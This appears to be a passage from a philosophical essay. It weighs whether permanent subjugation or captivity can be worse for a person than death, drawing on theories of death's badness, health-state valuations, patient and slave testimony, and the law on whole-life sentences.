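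Extinction is different because the disempowered still exist. Kamm thinks people can fear extinction separately from missing out on good things. *What Does Ivan Ilyich Need To Be Rescued From?* explains that Ivan, the dying judge in Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, fears both losing pleasures such as playing with his grandchildren and ceasing to exist. He also fears that he has wasted his life and can no longer put it right. A disempowered person might share this last fear if her rulers would never let her make amends, but she need not fear extinction.

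Nagel also suspected that deprivation does not fully explain why death is bad. He had answered Lucretius by arguing that nobody could have been born much earlier, since anyone born then would have been someone else. Robert Nozick suggested a case in which this answer fails. In it, people grow from spores that have existed for ages, and scientists learn to hatch them thousands of years early. Someone who hatched at the usual time might regret the years she had missed, but Nagel thought her regret would differ from what many people feel about death. He concluded that an account based on lost possibilities leaves out something about "the future prospect of permanent nothingness".

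Kamm tries to isolate the badness of extinction with a character called Limbo Man, who has a fixed amount of good life left and can live it now or after a coma. He chooses the coma, which gives him no extra good but postpones the time when everything will be over for him. Kamm thinks this preference can be reasonable.

Christopher Belshaw, reviewing *Almost Over*, thinks Limbo Man is mistaken to want his last year postponed by a century, since he would spend it among strangers. Belshaw then removes this drawback by supposing that everything on Earth stops for the century, so that the postponed year is exactly like the one Limbo Man could have had now. Even then, Belshaw sees no reason to want the delay. Timmerman (2021), in *Annihilation Isn't Bad For You*, suspects that people who sympathise with Limbo Man are imagining extra benefits, such as living to see a child graduate.

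Even if his preference is reasonable, it might be weak. According to Timmerman, Kamm suggests that the extra time could break a tie between equally good options. But extinction would have to be worth more than 80 units to put death above captivity for the person in the example, and a tie-breaker wouldn't be worth that much.

Someone whose rulers destroyed her mind could perhaps suffer extinction without dying. In the first printing of his essay, Nagel wrote that there was "some doubt" whether the man whose brain injury left him like a contented infant still existed. If he no longer existed, he had lost everything Kamm thinks a person loses by dying. Few forms of disempowerment would do this, but for those that did, extinction would no longer be a reason to rank death higher.

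Kamm also thinks that the badness of a death depends on how much good life the person has already had. A 2024 review of *Almost Over* in *Mind* discusses her example of a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old, whom the reviewer calls Tom and Filippa. Tom would lose five good years by dying and Filippa twenty, but Kamm thinks Tom's death is worse for him than Filippa's is for her, and that an agent should save him first. The reviewer replies that Tom's life may have gone worse than Filippa's without his death being a greater loss. On Voorhoeve's view, a person's claim is already stronger the worse off she would be without help, so adding Kamm's factor to the size of the loss would count Tom's short life twice.

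### Annihilation as a separate evil

The South African philosopher David Benatar gives extinction more weight. He believes that people would have been better off never coming into existence, but in *The Human Predicament* (2017) he denies that they should therefore welcome death. As Timmerman explains, Benatar thinks that people have an interest in continuing to exist as well as in the good things they would enjoy. Death defeats both interests, so it can be bad in one way even for someone with nothing good ahead of her.

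Benatar thinks this solves the deprivation account's problem with people who were about to die anyway, such as the officer in the charge of the Light Brigade. He can say that such a death is still very bad because it annihilates the person. He could say the same about a woman who dies just before a coup that would have made her a captive.

Benatar doesn't say how bad annihilation is. If it counts as a loss of 100 units, death at 40 is a loss of 500 units, compared with 480 for becoming a captive, so the order reverses again. Nagel's value of being alive grows with every year lived, but the badness of annihilation is the same however long the captivity lasts. So at −2 units a year, the captive's life becomes worse than death once her captivity lasts more than fifty years.

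But the captive will die too, and the full 100 units would count against an early death only if she could avoid annihilation altogether. If annihilation is as bad at 80 as at 40, it adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. It affects the ranking only if we add Benatar's further claim, which Limbo Man would accept, that being annihilated sooner is worse, other things equal.

Timmerman argues that this further claim leads to absurd choices. If delaying annihilation is worth anything, it must be worth some pain, such as a millisecond of agony for each extra week. Someone who could repeat this trade forever would then suffer infinite pain merely to keep existing, with nothing good in her life. Benatar could reply that each further delay is worth less, so their total value has a limit. Timmerman finds this reply ad hoc and thinks suffering even a limited amount for such an existence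 would be foolish.

Timmerman gives the example of Diego, who is dying of cancer and has nothing good ahead of him. Diego can die painlessly now, or he can suffer for a while and then exist forever in a state that is neither good nor bad. If his suffering would be slightly less bad than annihilation, Benatar's view implies that he should choose to suffer. Timmerman thinks Diego should choose to die, and expects most people without a stake in the debate to agree.

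The example is convincing if Diego would spend eternity in a coma, but less convincing if he would be conscious, because anyone who shares Nagel's view will suspect that a conscious life without pleasure or pain is worth something. The example also doesn't rule out that continued existence has a very small value, which people might overlook next to the pain.

Benatar could also say that annihilation and some amounts of pain are on a par, with neither clearly worse. Then, for some range of bad lives, neither the captive's claim nor a claim against death would be clearly stronger. Timmerman objects that this range must have limits, since an eternity of agony is clearly worse than annihilation, and that any limits would be arbitrary. But many comparisons have vague boundaries.

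Timmerman also explains why people might regret a death that deprives them of nothing. Like McMahan in the case of Joe, he counts the causes of the death together. He adds that people's feelings about a death need not match how bad it is. He imagines that Suzy is about to die of a heart defect, and that her friend Ned tries to make her death less bad by hiring someone to torture her if she recovers. Ned succeeds, because Suzy now has nothing good to lose by dying. But he hasn't given her any reason to be less sad about the long life she will miss. Similarly, a woman whom the leaders of a coup would have held captive can still lament the free life she might have had.

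These explanations leave less need to posit Benatar's extra evil. If that evil exists, a claim against death could be stronger than the claims of people whose captivity is only slightly worse than nonexistence. But Benatar accepts that continued life can be bad enough to make death the better option.

### Desires that give a reason to live

Nagel, Kamm and Benatar all give reasons to rank death higher, but the philosopher Bernard Williams gives a reason to rank some kinds of disempowerment as high. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he argues that wanting something gives a person a reason to resist whatever would stop her from getting it, and death would stop her from getting most of what she wants.

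In *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, McMahan explains why only some desires give a person a reason to stay alive. Someone with an itch wants to scratch it, but she would be just as happy if the itch went away, so the desire gives her no reason to go on living. Williams calls such desires conditional. A categorical desire, such as a wish to see a daughter grow up, does give her a reason. Williams describes a woman who has lived for more than three hundred years by taking an elixir, but who no longer cares about anything and refuses to take it again.

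Subjugation can frustrate categorical desires or destroy them. Suppose a woman lives for her daughter and for her campaign to reform the courts. A coup could leave her still wanting to reform the courts but unable to, or her rulers could wear her down until she stopped wanting to.

The second outcome might seem less bad, since a desire that no longer exists can't be frustrated. An Epicurean can make the same point about death, which ends a person's desires by ending the person. McMahan replies that what matters with categorical desires is satisfying them. If someone survives the loss of such a desire, losing it is no substitute for getting what she wanted, unless she was ashamed of the desire and wished to be rid of it. He infers that losing these desires is also bad for people who die. The inference starts from the harm to survivors, so anyone who accepts it must agree that rulers harm the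 campaigner by extinguishing her ambition.

On this account, a survivor who has lost all her categorical desires, or any chance of satisfying them, has lost everything she would have lost by dying. She may be worse off than someone who dies, because she still has conditional desires, such as wanting her pain to stop, and captivity can frustrate these every day, while death would only remove them.

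The ward would usually keep most of her reasons to live. She could see her daughter grow up even if she had to abandon the courts. But a revolutionary who cared about nothing except politics could lose all her reasons to live by becoming a ward. Her claim against disempowerment could then be about as strong as a claim against death, even though she would live comfortably.

McMahan thinks the account leaves out too much of what death takes away. A sleeping baby may have no categorical desires, so on this account death would not be bad for it until it woke up. Adults also come to value things they didn't want before. Some people agree to have a child only because their partner wants one, then find that being a parent matters more than anything they had cared about. A teenager who dies may lose mostly goods of this kind, because he has little interest yet in what would matter to him in middle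 age.

The revolutionary could also discover such goods if she lives on as a ward, but not if she dies. She might now regard a contented life under her rulers as a betrayal of her cause. McMahan believes that death can harm a person by depriving her even of goods she would now consider corrupt, though he admits this is controversial. If he is right, her future happiness as a ward counts in favour of her survival whatever she thinks of it now, and her claim against disempowerment is again weaker than the claim against death.

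A defender of Williams could say that death is also bad because it prevents future desires from forming. McMahan objects that never being born would then usually be worse than dying, since it prevents even more desires.

Williams's account also has the ugly consequence that killing a woman takes nothing more from her if her rulers have already destroyed her categorical desires, however likely she was to find new reasons to live. But she has lost as much as death would take only if her subjugation also prevents her from finding those reasons. That may be true of the captive. It is true of the subject only if her rulers would break every new attachment she formed, in which case her years would be worth much less than 4 units.

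## Fates worse than death

Suppose two people have the same prospects, and one dies while the other permanently loses her freedom. The second loses more only if the life left to her is worth less than nothing. People have often said that slavery, severe illness or foreign rule is worse than death, but they have not always meant that the victim would be better off dead.

### Four meanings of the phrase

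Some experiences are worse than being unconscious. A patient who asks for a general anaesthetic would rather feel nothing for an hour than feel the surgeon's knife, but she doesn't want to die. An hour of agony would make her life slightly worse, but the good years that follow could easily make up for it.

A person's whole remaining life can also be worse than none, if the bad in it outweighs the good. Timmerman gives the example of a man in the final stages of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerves that control the muscles. The man has only overwhelming agony ahead of him, and Timmerman thinks death is good for him on balance.

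Some people call a life worse than death because they would choose death over it. A father might rather die than have his children spend years nursing him, even if he would enjoy those years. His choice depends on everything he cares about, not only on how well his own life would go.

Finally, some treatment degrades its victim more than killing would. Guards who make a prisoner crawl and bark like a dog may insult him more gravely than an enemy who shoots at him in battle. But if he goes home the next day and lives happily to 80, he has lost far less than he would have by dying.

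The strength of a person's claim depends most directly on whether her remaining life under subjugation would be worse than no further life, because this determines whether subjugation or death is the greater loss. Terrible moments matter because they lower the value of that life. Her willingness to give it up is evidence of its value, though sometimes poor evidence. Degradation can also strengthen her complaint without making her life any worse, as in Scanlon's objections about status.

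### How economists value a life below zero

Health economists have spent decades asking the public which states of health are worse than being dead. They use the answers to calculate quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. Many use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The older version allows three answers to each question and so describes 243 states, while the newer one allows five and describes 3,125.

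In a time trade-off interview, a member of the public imagines living in one of these states for ten years and then dying. The interviewer asks how many years of full health would be just as good. If she says six, the state has a value of 0.6. The method doesn't work for a state she considers worse than death, because she would prefer even a single healthy day to ten years in it.

To value a state that a person considers worse than death, interviewers traditionally asked her to compare dying at once with living for ten more years, partly in that state and partly in full health. They varied the mix until she found the two options equally good. Suppose death has a value of 0 and a healthy year has a value of 1. If she needs *x* healthy years to make up for 10 − *x* bad ones, the value *v* of a bad year must satisfy (10 − *x*)*v* + *x* = 0, so *v* = −*x*/(10 − *x*).

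This formula can give huge negative numbers, so the economists who produced the British values in the 1990s rescaled them by dividing −*x* by 10 instead:

| Healthy years she needs | Value from the formula | Value after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 9 | −9 | −0.9 |

Rescaling never moves a state across zero, but it greatly changes how far below zero the state falls. A newer method also limits the values people can give. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023), in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, describe interviews in which people consider ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state. Someone who would accept five healthy years in place of all twenty gives the bad state a value of −0.5. Someone who would rather die at once gives it −1, the lowest value allowed, however terrible she thinks it is.

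The share of states that fall below zero has also varied. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, explain that the older British values came from interviews with 3,395 people, who each judged 13 imaginary states. About a third of the 243 states came out as worse than dead. With the newer questionnaire, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, put only 5.1% of states below zero. But NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, declined to recommend their values after reviewers questioned the data and modelling (*EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, NICE, 2026).

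Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) used 1,200 new interviews to derive replacement values in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt them (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). The worst state now has a value of −0.567, close to the old figure of −0.594 (ISPOR, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*). Both values are below zero, which means that two large groups, interviewed about thirty years apart, on average judged some possible states of health to be worse than being dead.

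These averages don't show how much respondents disagree. In *A new method for valuing health*, 18 of 76 respondents never preferred immediate death to any of the states presented to them. Fourteen of the 18 could not think of any health problem so bad that they would rather die at once than live with it for ten years. Answers also vary with context. In the experiment in *Does context matter?*, British respondents' choices put 12.2% of states below death when the researchers gave no background, but 24.6% when they described a patient with three months to live and limited support.

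Some critics doubt that anyone can make such comparisons. *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states* likens comparing a health state with being dead to comparing apples with the square root of minus one. Feldman's reply to Silverstein also applies here. Respondents can compare a longer life with a shorter one, though it is harder for them to know what the longer life would be like.

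### What patients expect to find unbearable

Some people fear dementia or coma more than severe pain. Patrick, Starks and colleagues (1994), in *Measuring Preferences for Health States Worse than Death*, asked healthy adults and nursing home residents about severe constant pain, dementia and coma. Most respondents rated the pain as better than death, but they more often rated dementia and coma as equal to or worse than death. We can conclude little about the nursing home residents from these results, because most of them could not complete or understand the tasks.

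The ratings for coma are puzzling if "worse than death" refers only to how a life feels, since a person in a deep coma feels nothing. Nagel's view is that people would be indifferent between a permanent coma and death, which explains why someone might rate the two equally. Anyone who rates coma as worse must care about something besides how it feels, such as her dignity or what years of hospital visits would do to her family.

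Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern surveyed 180 seriously ill patients, all at least 60 years old, at a Philadelphia hospital in 2015 and 2016. Rubin describes the results in CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?* The patients rated ten conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?* reports that more than half rated bowel and bladder incontinence as worse than death, and more than half said the same about relying on a breathing machine. Majorities also rated being confined to bed, always confused, fed through a tube or in constant need of care as no better than death.

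Fewer than 5% of the patients thought using a wheelchair would be worse than death, and over three-quarters thought life with constant moderate pain would be better than death. The patients therefore seem to have feared dependence and loss of control more than pain or limited movement. But the pain in the survey was moderate, and the patients weren't asked to explain their ratings.

Interviews give a better idea of why people consider some states no better than death. Catherine Auriemma led a study of 29 seriously ill older people, discussed in a SAGE Palliative Medicine podcast (2022). The states they judged this way most often involved burdening their loved ones or being unable to maintain human connections. Gudat, Ohnsorge and colleagues (2019), in *How palliative care patients' feelings of being a burden to others*, drew on 248 interviews with 62 patients, their relatives and professionals,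 and found that concern for others was an important reason for feeling like a burden.

A patient's reason for wanting to die affects her claim. Losing all contact with other people would make her own life worse. But if she wants to die because she would exhaust her daughter, she may be giving up years that would be good for her. Her wish should strongly influence how others treat her, but it doesn't show that she would lose more from illness than from death.

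### What people report from the inside

Most of Rubin's patients were not living in the conditions they rated. William Peace, who had been paralysed since he was 18, replied to the survey in Bad Cripple's *States Worse than Death* (2016). He had experienced six of the ten conditions and described his quality of life as quite good. He wrote that incontinence was a problem to manage and did not determine the worth of his life. Peace overstated the results by counting patients who rated a condition equal to death as having rated it worse. But he was right that people who had lived with these conditions could have told the researchers something that people without that experience could not.

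Bernfort and colleagues looked for such people in a survey of 6,611 Swedes aged 65 or over. The older British values placed 115 respondents in states worse than dead. About 45% of them described themselves as happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied with their lives. These questions were not about whether life was worth living, so even an unhappy respondent might have said that it was.

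Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme test. It usually results from a brainstem stroke and leaves patients conscious but unable to speak or move their limbs. Many can at first communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association and analysed 65 replies from people who had had the syndrome for one to 28 years. About half had recovered some speech, and 70% could move a limb a little.

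Patients rated their well-being from +5 (as good as the best period of their lives before the stroke) to −5 (as bad as their worst period ever). Forty-seven rated it zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4. Only four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia said they wanted it.

The sample probably makes life with the syndrome look better than it is. Patients in more pain were less likely to answer the questions about quality of life, and most needed a carer's help to reply. If all 103 members whom the researchers could not include were unhappy, only 28% of the association would be happy. Still, 47 people said they were happy in a condition that many others regard as unbearable.

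The scale also has no point that means "no better than being dead". A patient who answers −4 feels almost as bad as she did at the worst time of her life, but most people have lived through their worst time and are glad they did. The answers about resuscitation are hard to interpret too. If their hearts stopped, 58% of patients, including about half of those who reported being happy, did not want doctors to revive them. Perhaps these happy patients feared further brain damage, or were content to live but would not fight to go on living.

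For *A european survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues*, Demertzi, Jox and colleagues (2014) surveyed 3,332 people at conferences, a third of them doctors. Of these, 56% said they would not want to be kept alive if they had locked-in syndrome. That figure is far higher than the small share of patients who wanted euthanasia, but close to the 58% who refused resuscitation. Outsiders' and patients' views differ more clearly on happiness. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) reviewed the research in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* and concluded that patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives tend to assume.

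Rubin suggests that people misjudge such conditions because they focus on the one thing that would change and forget everything that would stay the same, and because they underestimate how well they would adapt. In Bruno and colleagues' survey, patients who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. Adaptation would explain this, but so would unhappy patients dying sooner. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) is more informative because it followed the same patients over six years. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% of the 39 patients reported a stable or improved quality of life.

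Patients may also change what they mean by a good life, perhaps by comparing themselves with other patients. Bruno and colleagues tried to prevent this by tying the scale to each patient's own memories.

Whether outsiders or patients judge a state matters in practice. Schneider (2021) points out in *The QALY is ableist* that if a state has a negative value, an economist must count extending a life in that state as a loss, even though patients usually find their lives well worth living. The public may be entitled to decide how to spend its money, but an individual's claim depends on how her own life would go, and patients generally know more about that than outsiders do.

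### From illness to subjugation

Free people who imagine life under permanent rule probably make some of the same mistakes. They may think of the orders they would have to obey and forget the friends they would still have. So a free person's claim that she would rather die than live like the subject is weak evidence that the subject's life is worth less than nothing. The locked-in patients also show that someone can lose control of nearly her whole body and still consider herself happy.

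But rulers, unlike an illness, might deliberately stop people from adapting. About two-thirds of Bruno and colleagues' patients lived at home, the same share had a partner, and 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships. Rulers can send people away from home and separate families. Unhappy patients were more likely to be anxious, to have recovered no speech, and to be dissatisfied with their recreation and their ability to get about. An oppressive government can affect all of these, though the survey doesn't show that they caused the unhappiness.

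Peace's account supports the same conclusion. He blamed much of what people dread about disability on how others treat disabled people, such as leaving them in nursing homes in wheelchairs that don't fit. Dependence is very different when the people someone depends on are free to ignore them. The evidence from illness therefore somewhat supports a positive figure for the subject, who has a decent home and enough to eat. It gives little reason to raise the captive's figure, because her captors prevent her from building a good life in the ways patients do.

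Patients' reports are also more useful because most patients remember being healthy, whereas a girl born under permanent rule cannot compare her life with a time when she was free.

### Slavery and social death

Former slaves could often compare life in slavery with death. In his *Narrative* (1845), the American abolitionist Frederick Douglass wrote that learning to read had made him understand his condition so well that he often wished himself dead. He had no doubt that he would have killed himself "but for the hope of being free". His account suggests that he thought life as a slave was worth living only while he had some hope of escape.

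Harriet Jacobs described a similar conflict in *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861). She sometimes wished that her baby son would die before he learned what it meant to be a slave, but when he fell dangerously ill, she prayed harder for his life than she had ever prayed for his death. She then reproached herself, writing that "death is better than slavery". It isn't obvious whether her considered judgement or her prayer better reflects what his life would have been worth to him.

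Jacobs later hid for nearly seven years in a cramped, dark space under her grandmother's roof. She wrote that she would have chosen this over her life as a slave, "though white people considered it an easy one". Outsiders tend to overestimate how bad life with a disability is, but these outsiders, who had an interest in thinking her slavery easy, underestimated how bad it was. Because people misjudge other people's lives in both directions, we can't apply a general correction to the subject's figure.

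These books are not a representative sample of slaves' opinions. The narrators had escaped, which most slaves never did, and they wrote to win support for abolition. Slaves who had lost all hope were less likely to leave a record. The narratives show that intelligent people with direct experience sometimes judged slavery to be worse than death, but not how often a slave's life was actually worse than death.

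The sociologist Orlando Patterson compares slavery with death in another sense in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982). He defines slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". By natal alienation he means that society recognised no rights or duties between a slave and her parents, children or ancestors, so her master could sell her children even if she loved them. Patterson argues that slavery often began as a substitute for death, either in war or as a punishment. The master spared the captive's life only as long as the captive submitted, and the captive no longer belonged to any community in his own right.

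Social death partly describes a slave's status, so it is closest to the idea of treatment more degrading than killing. It also directly threatens a slave's well-being, because a mother who knows that her owner may sell her children can never feel secure in her family. But the word "death" can mislead. The historian Vincent Brown argued in 2009 that scholars had too often treated Patterson's abstraction as a description of how slaves actually lived. Slaves mourned their dead, raised children and built communities, and Brown thought their struggle to do so was central to their history. If he is right, a socially dead person may still have a great deal to lose by dying.

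### Hook and Russell on nuclear war

During the Cold War, people argued about whole nations in similar terms. In 1958, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook debated nuclear disarmament in *The New Leader*, an American magazine. Russell believed that worldwide communist rule would be a disaster, but a lesser one than a war that might destroy humanity. Hook answered that survival was not the highest value, and that people who would sacrifice anything to stay alive would betray anyone.

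Their opponents sometimes simplified these positions. Christianity Today, which was hostile to Russell, repeated a report that he expected disarmament to bring communist domination and preferred this to the prospect of nuclear war. A writer in The Harvard Crimson pointed out that Russell nowhere advocated surrender in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959). Hook did not recommend nuclear war. In a later essay, Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think that the West had to choose between war and surrender, since the balance of terror might last until both sides agreed to controlled disarmament. He warned that if the West disarmed alone, it could end up both communist and dead.

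Hook's willingness to risk war is compatible with thinking that life under communism would be much better than death. Suppose a woman of 40 will certainly become a subject unless she resists. If she resists, she will die with probability *p* and otherwise live in freedom. On the figures used so far, her life as a subject is worth 160 units and her free life 400, so resisting is better for her if 400(1 − *p*) is more than 160, and she should accept any risk of death below 60%. To avoid becoming a ward, she should accept any risk below 30%. People who risk their lives for freedom show that they value it highly, but they need not think they would be better off dead than without it.

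Saying that one would rather die than surrender can also be useful even if it isn't true. A country that convinces its enemies it will never surrender may avoid both war and conquest. Statements made in such a conflict are therefore a poor guide to how people would rate life after defeat.

Hook also compared communism with Nazism and asked why resisting communism should be wicked if resisting Hitler was justified. The comparison has some force, but a nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people who had not chosen to resist. A woman who would rather die than live under a dictator may risk her own life to avoid it, but her neighbour who would rather live also has a claim.

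The two philosophers were mostly comparing the fates of civilisations. Russell's strongest reason was that extinction would end all of human history, but that doesn't strengthen any one person's claim. For an individual, Russell's ranking of extinction as worse than communist rule holds if life under that rule would be worth living. It was for a great many people, though not for everyone in the labour camps.

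### Could the victim choose death?

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke discusses a man who has forfeited his life by an act that deserves death, and whose captor puts him to work instead of killing him. Locke writes that the captor does him no injury, because if the slave ever finds that the hardship of slavery outweighs the value of his life, he can resist his master and so "draw on himself the death he desires".

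Someone could turn this into a general argument that subjugation is never worse than death. If a victim's life is worth living, she is better off than if she had died. If it isn't, she can choose death, and will have lost no more than if she had died at the start.

Locke could not easily have accepted the general argument. He was writing about people who had forfeited their lives, and he thought that everyone else had a duty to preserve themselves. An innocent woman has not forfeited her life, so on his view she isn't free to escape by choosing death, as the general argument would allow.

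Even if one rejects Locke's view of that duty, the argument works only if the way out is immediate, certain and adds no further harm. The captive's forty years are worth −80 units, so she loses 480, compared with 400 for someone who dies. If she could die at once, she would also lose 400. If she took five years to conclude that her life would not improve, she would lose 410. If her captors had a one in four chance of keeping her alive against her will, her expected loss would be 420 even if she tried to die immediately. The option of dying reduces the difference between captivity and death, but any delay or risk of failure leaves captivity worse.

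Captors often keep people alive against their will. In his *Interesting Narrative* (1789), Olaudah Equiano describes the crew of a slave ship flogging a man for "attempting to prefer death to slavery". Some historians doubt that Equiano made this voyage, but slave traders had a financial motive to prevent such deaths. Rulers who could watch a captive constantly, or change what she wanted, might remove the option of suicide completely.

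A captive may also have reasons to stay alive that have nothing to do with her own good. Jacobs had often prayed for death, but wrote that after her son was born she did not want to die unless he could die too. A desire theorist might reply that living on was good for her because she most wanted to protect him, but this stretches the idea of a person's good too far. The economist Amartya Sen uses "commitment" for choices that people make even though they expect to be worse off as a result, and a mother who endures captivity for her child's sake seems to be making one.

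Most slaves did not kill themselves, which is some evidence that their lives were worth living, but it is far from proof. People also go on living because they fear dying, believe that suicide is a sin, or hope for a rescue that never comes. A captive with a reasonable chance of freedom may be right to wait, and still turn out to have lost more than she would have by dying.

A wish to die is also unreliable evidence that a fate is worse than death. Bruno and colleagues advise doctors to tell patients who have recently developed locked-in syndrome that they have a good chance of being happy again, and to propose waiting before any decision to end their lives. Well-being may take up to a year to settle. If these patients' wishes changed as they adapted, a captive's despair in her first months might also be a poor guide to how she would feel over the next forty years.

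The time trade-off interviews that start with ten healthy years have a related problem. A respondent who assumed she could die as soon as those years ended would not give up any of them to avoid the bad years that followed, so her answers would never place a state below zero, however dreadful she thought it. To value the state, she has to imagine living through it.

If a captive can die whenever she wants and does so on the first day, the argument shows that her loss is no greater than the loss from death. But her loss is no smaller either, because captivity took away her whole free future, so her captors cannot answer her complaint by pointing out that they left her a way to die.

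## What irreversibility adds

Captivity can end while the captive is still alive, because her rulers might let her go or someone might overthrow them. Permanent disempowerment rules this out, and many people would say this is a large part of what makes it so terrible. But permanence might make the loss worse in itself, or only make it last longer.

### Counting the same years twice

The figures for the ward, the subject and the captive already cover 40 years of powerlessness for each of them. The subject loses 6 units a year, or 240 in total. If she fully regained her freedom after one year, she would lose only 6. The other 234 units are lost because her powerlessness is permanent, so adding a further amount for permanence would count the same years twice.

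Suppose two women live as subjects from the age of 40 until they die at 80. The first woman's rulers could easily have fallen in that time but were lucky, while nobody could ever have removed the second woman's rulers. Neither woman knows how secure her rulers are, and the two women's days are equally good. Each loses 240 units, and the only thing the first woman had that the second lacked was a chance that her rulers would fall, which they never did.

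Permanence matters in some further way only if it worsens a person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out, makes the years themselves worse, or prevents anyone from making up for the loss afterwards.

### The chance of release

Suppose the captive might go free after ten years. If she did, she would live ten years at −2 units each, then thirty free years at 8 units each instead of 10, because captivity would leave some lasting damage. That future is worth −20 + 240 = 220 units, compared with −80 if she never gets out. If the probability of release is *q*, the expected value of her future is 220*q* − 80(1 − *q*), or 300*q* − 80.

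| Chance of release after ten years | Expected value of her future | Expected net loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | −80 | 480 |
| 10% | −50 | 450 |
| 27% | About 0 | About 400 |
| 50% | 70 | 330 |
| Certain | 220 | 180 |

She would lose 400 units by dying, so captivity is worse for her than death if her chance of release is below about 27%, and better if it is higher. One woman could therefore have good reason to want to live while another, with the same cell and guards but a lower chance of release, would be better off dead.

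The chance of release she needs depends on when she would get out and how well she would recover. If she could be released only after thirty years, the chance would have to be 80% for the value of her future to reach zero. If she had to wait more than 32 years, the value would stay below zero even if release were certain. If she could be released after ten years, but captivity would damage her so badly that a free year was worth only 2 units, she would need a two in three chance. But if she could be released at the end of any year, a chance of about 1.2% each year would be enough.

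This doesn't refute the double-counting argument. A chance of release matters because it reduces the number of bad years the captive should expect, and the expected total already reflects this. A captive who had an even chance of release but never got out has lost 480 units, as much as one who never had any chance. But an agent has to choose before knowing what will happen, and so has to base the choice on each person's prospects.

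Permanence can change the ranking only for someone whose years in captivity are worse than nothing. If the subject regained her freedom after ten years, she would lose 120 units. Permanent captivity would double that loss to 240, because her later years would also be worth only 8 units each, but this is still well short of the 400 units she would lose by dying.

### Living without hope

Even if two people spend the same amount of time in captivity, the one who knows she will never get out may find each day harder, as Frederick Douglass's account of slavery suggests.

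The European Court of Human Rights relied on a similar idea in *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013). Three prisoners in England had challenged their whole life orders, under which they would die in prison unless a government minister released them. The published policy allowed release only for prisoners who were terminally ill or physically incapacitated and met several other conditions. By sixteen votes to one, the court found a breach of Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits inhuman or degrading punishment.

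The court accepted that a state may hold a dangerous prisoner until he dies. But it held that he must have some prospect of release, and that someone must be able to review whether his detention is still justified. The judges doubted that letting a man out to die at home or in a hospice counts as release. They also held that the breach occurs on the day of the sentence, not decades later, because a prisoner is entitled to know from the start what he must do to be considered for release. The British government had argued that a review would offer only a tenuous hope, which Article 3 did not require.

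Two of the prisoners submitted reports by clinical psychologists describing their depression, despair and deteriorating personalities. But the court gave three other reasons for its general rule. The grounds for punishing someone can weaken as he changes, and without a review nobody will notice. A prisoner whose sentence is fixed can never atone, however much he reforms. And taking away someone's freedom without giving him any chance to regain it is incompatible with human dignity.

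One of the judges, Ann Power-Forde, wrote separately that Article 3 includes what might be called "the right to hope". She thought hope is an essential part of being human, and that denying it to someone is degrading. Berry's *Life-With-Hope Sentencing* quotes the United States Supreme Court's related view that a sentence without parole makes "an irrevocable judgment about that person's value and place in society".

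These are mainly objections to how a state treats a prisoner, much like Scanlon's objection to principles that fail to respect a person's status. They could strengthen a claim against permanent subjugation without lowering the value of each year. They also apply more strongly to a subject who has done nothing wrong, because her rulers never had any justification for ruling her, while the first twenty years of a murderer's punishment may be justified.

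It is less clear that hopelessness makes people feel worse. Time magazine describes a study of 45 patients who had just had a colostomy, an operation that left them wearing an external pouch for their waste. Doctors told some patients that a second operation would reverse it in a few months, and told others it was permanent. The patients who expected a reversal adapted less well. Peter Ubel, one of the researchers, said that hope "has a dark side" because it can make people put off getting on with their lives. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the groups may explain the result.

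Some patients report the opposite. In the interviews for *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients*, people with a temporary opening in the abdomen found it easier to cope because they knew it would not last. One said a permanent opening would make them feel "more down", but that was a prediction, and people often underestimate how well they will adapt. Another patient, whose surgeon could not guarantee that a reversal would work, chose to keep the opening because it had become "part of me".

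These patients otherwise kept their ordinary lives, while a captive has much less of a life to turn to. Hope may hold back the ward, who could build a good life if she stopped waiting for her vote, but it may be the only thing that keeps the captive going. Suppose hope raises the value of each year of captivity from −2 to −1. The captive's future is then worth 230 units if she gets out after ten years and −40 if she never does. She would need only about a 15% chance of release, instead of 27%, for captivity to be no worse than death.

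The effect of hope depends on what a captive believes, whether or not her captivity is really permanent. A false expectation of release spares her despair, and she suffers it in full if she wrongly thinks she has no chance. If her rulers cared only about how she felt, they could lie to her. Power-Forde's right to hope would mean little if a lie could satisfy it, so the court required a genuine prospect of release.

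The captive's yearly figure should already include any despair she feels, as with resentment, so despair cannot count again as a further harm.

### Is death the only loss that nobody can undo?

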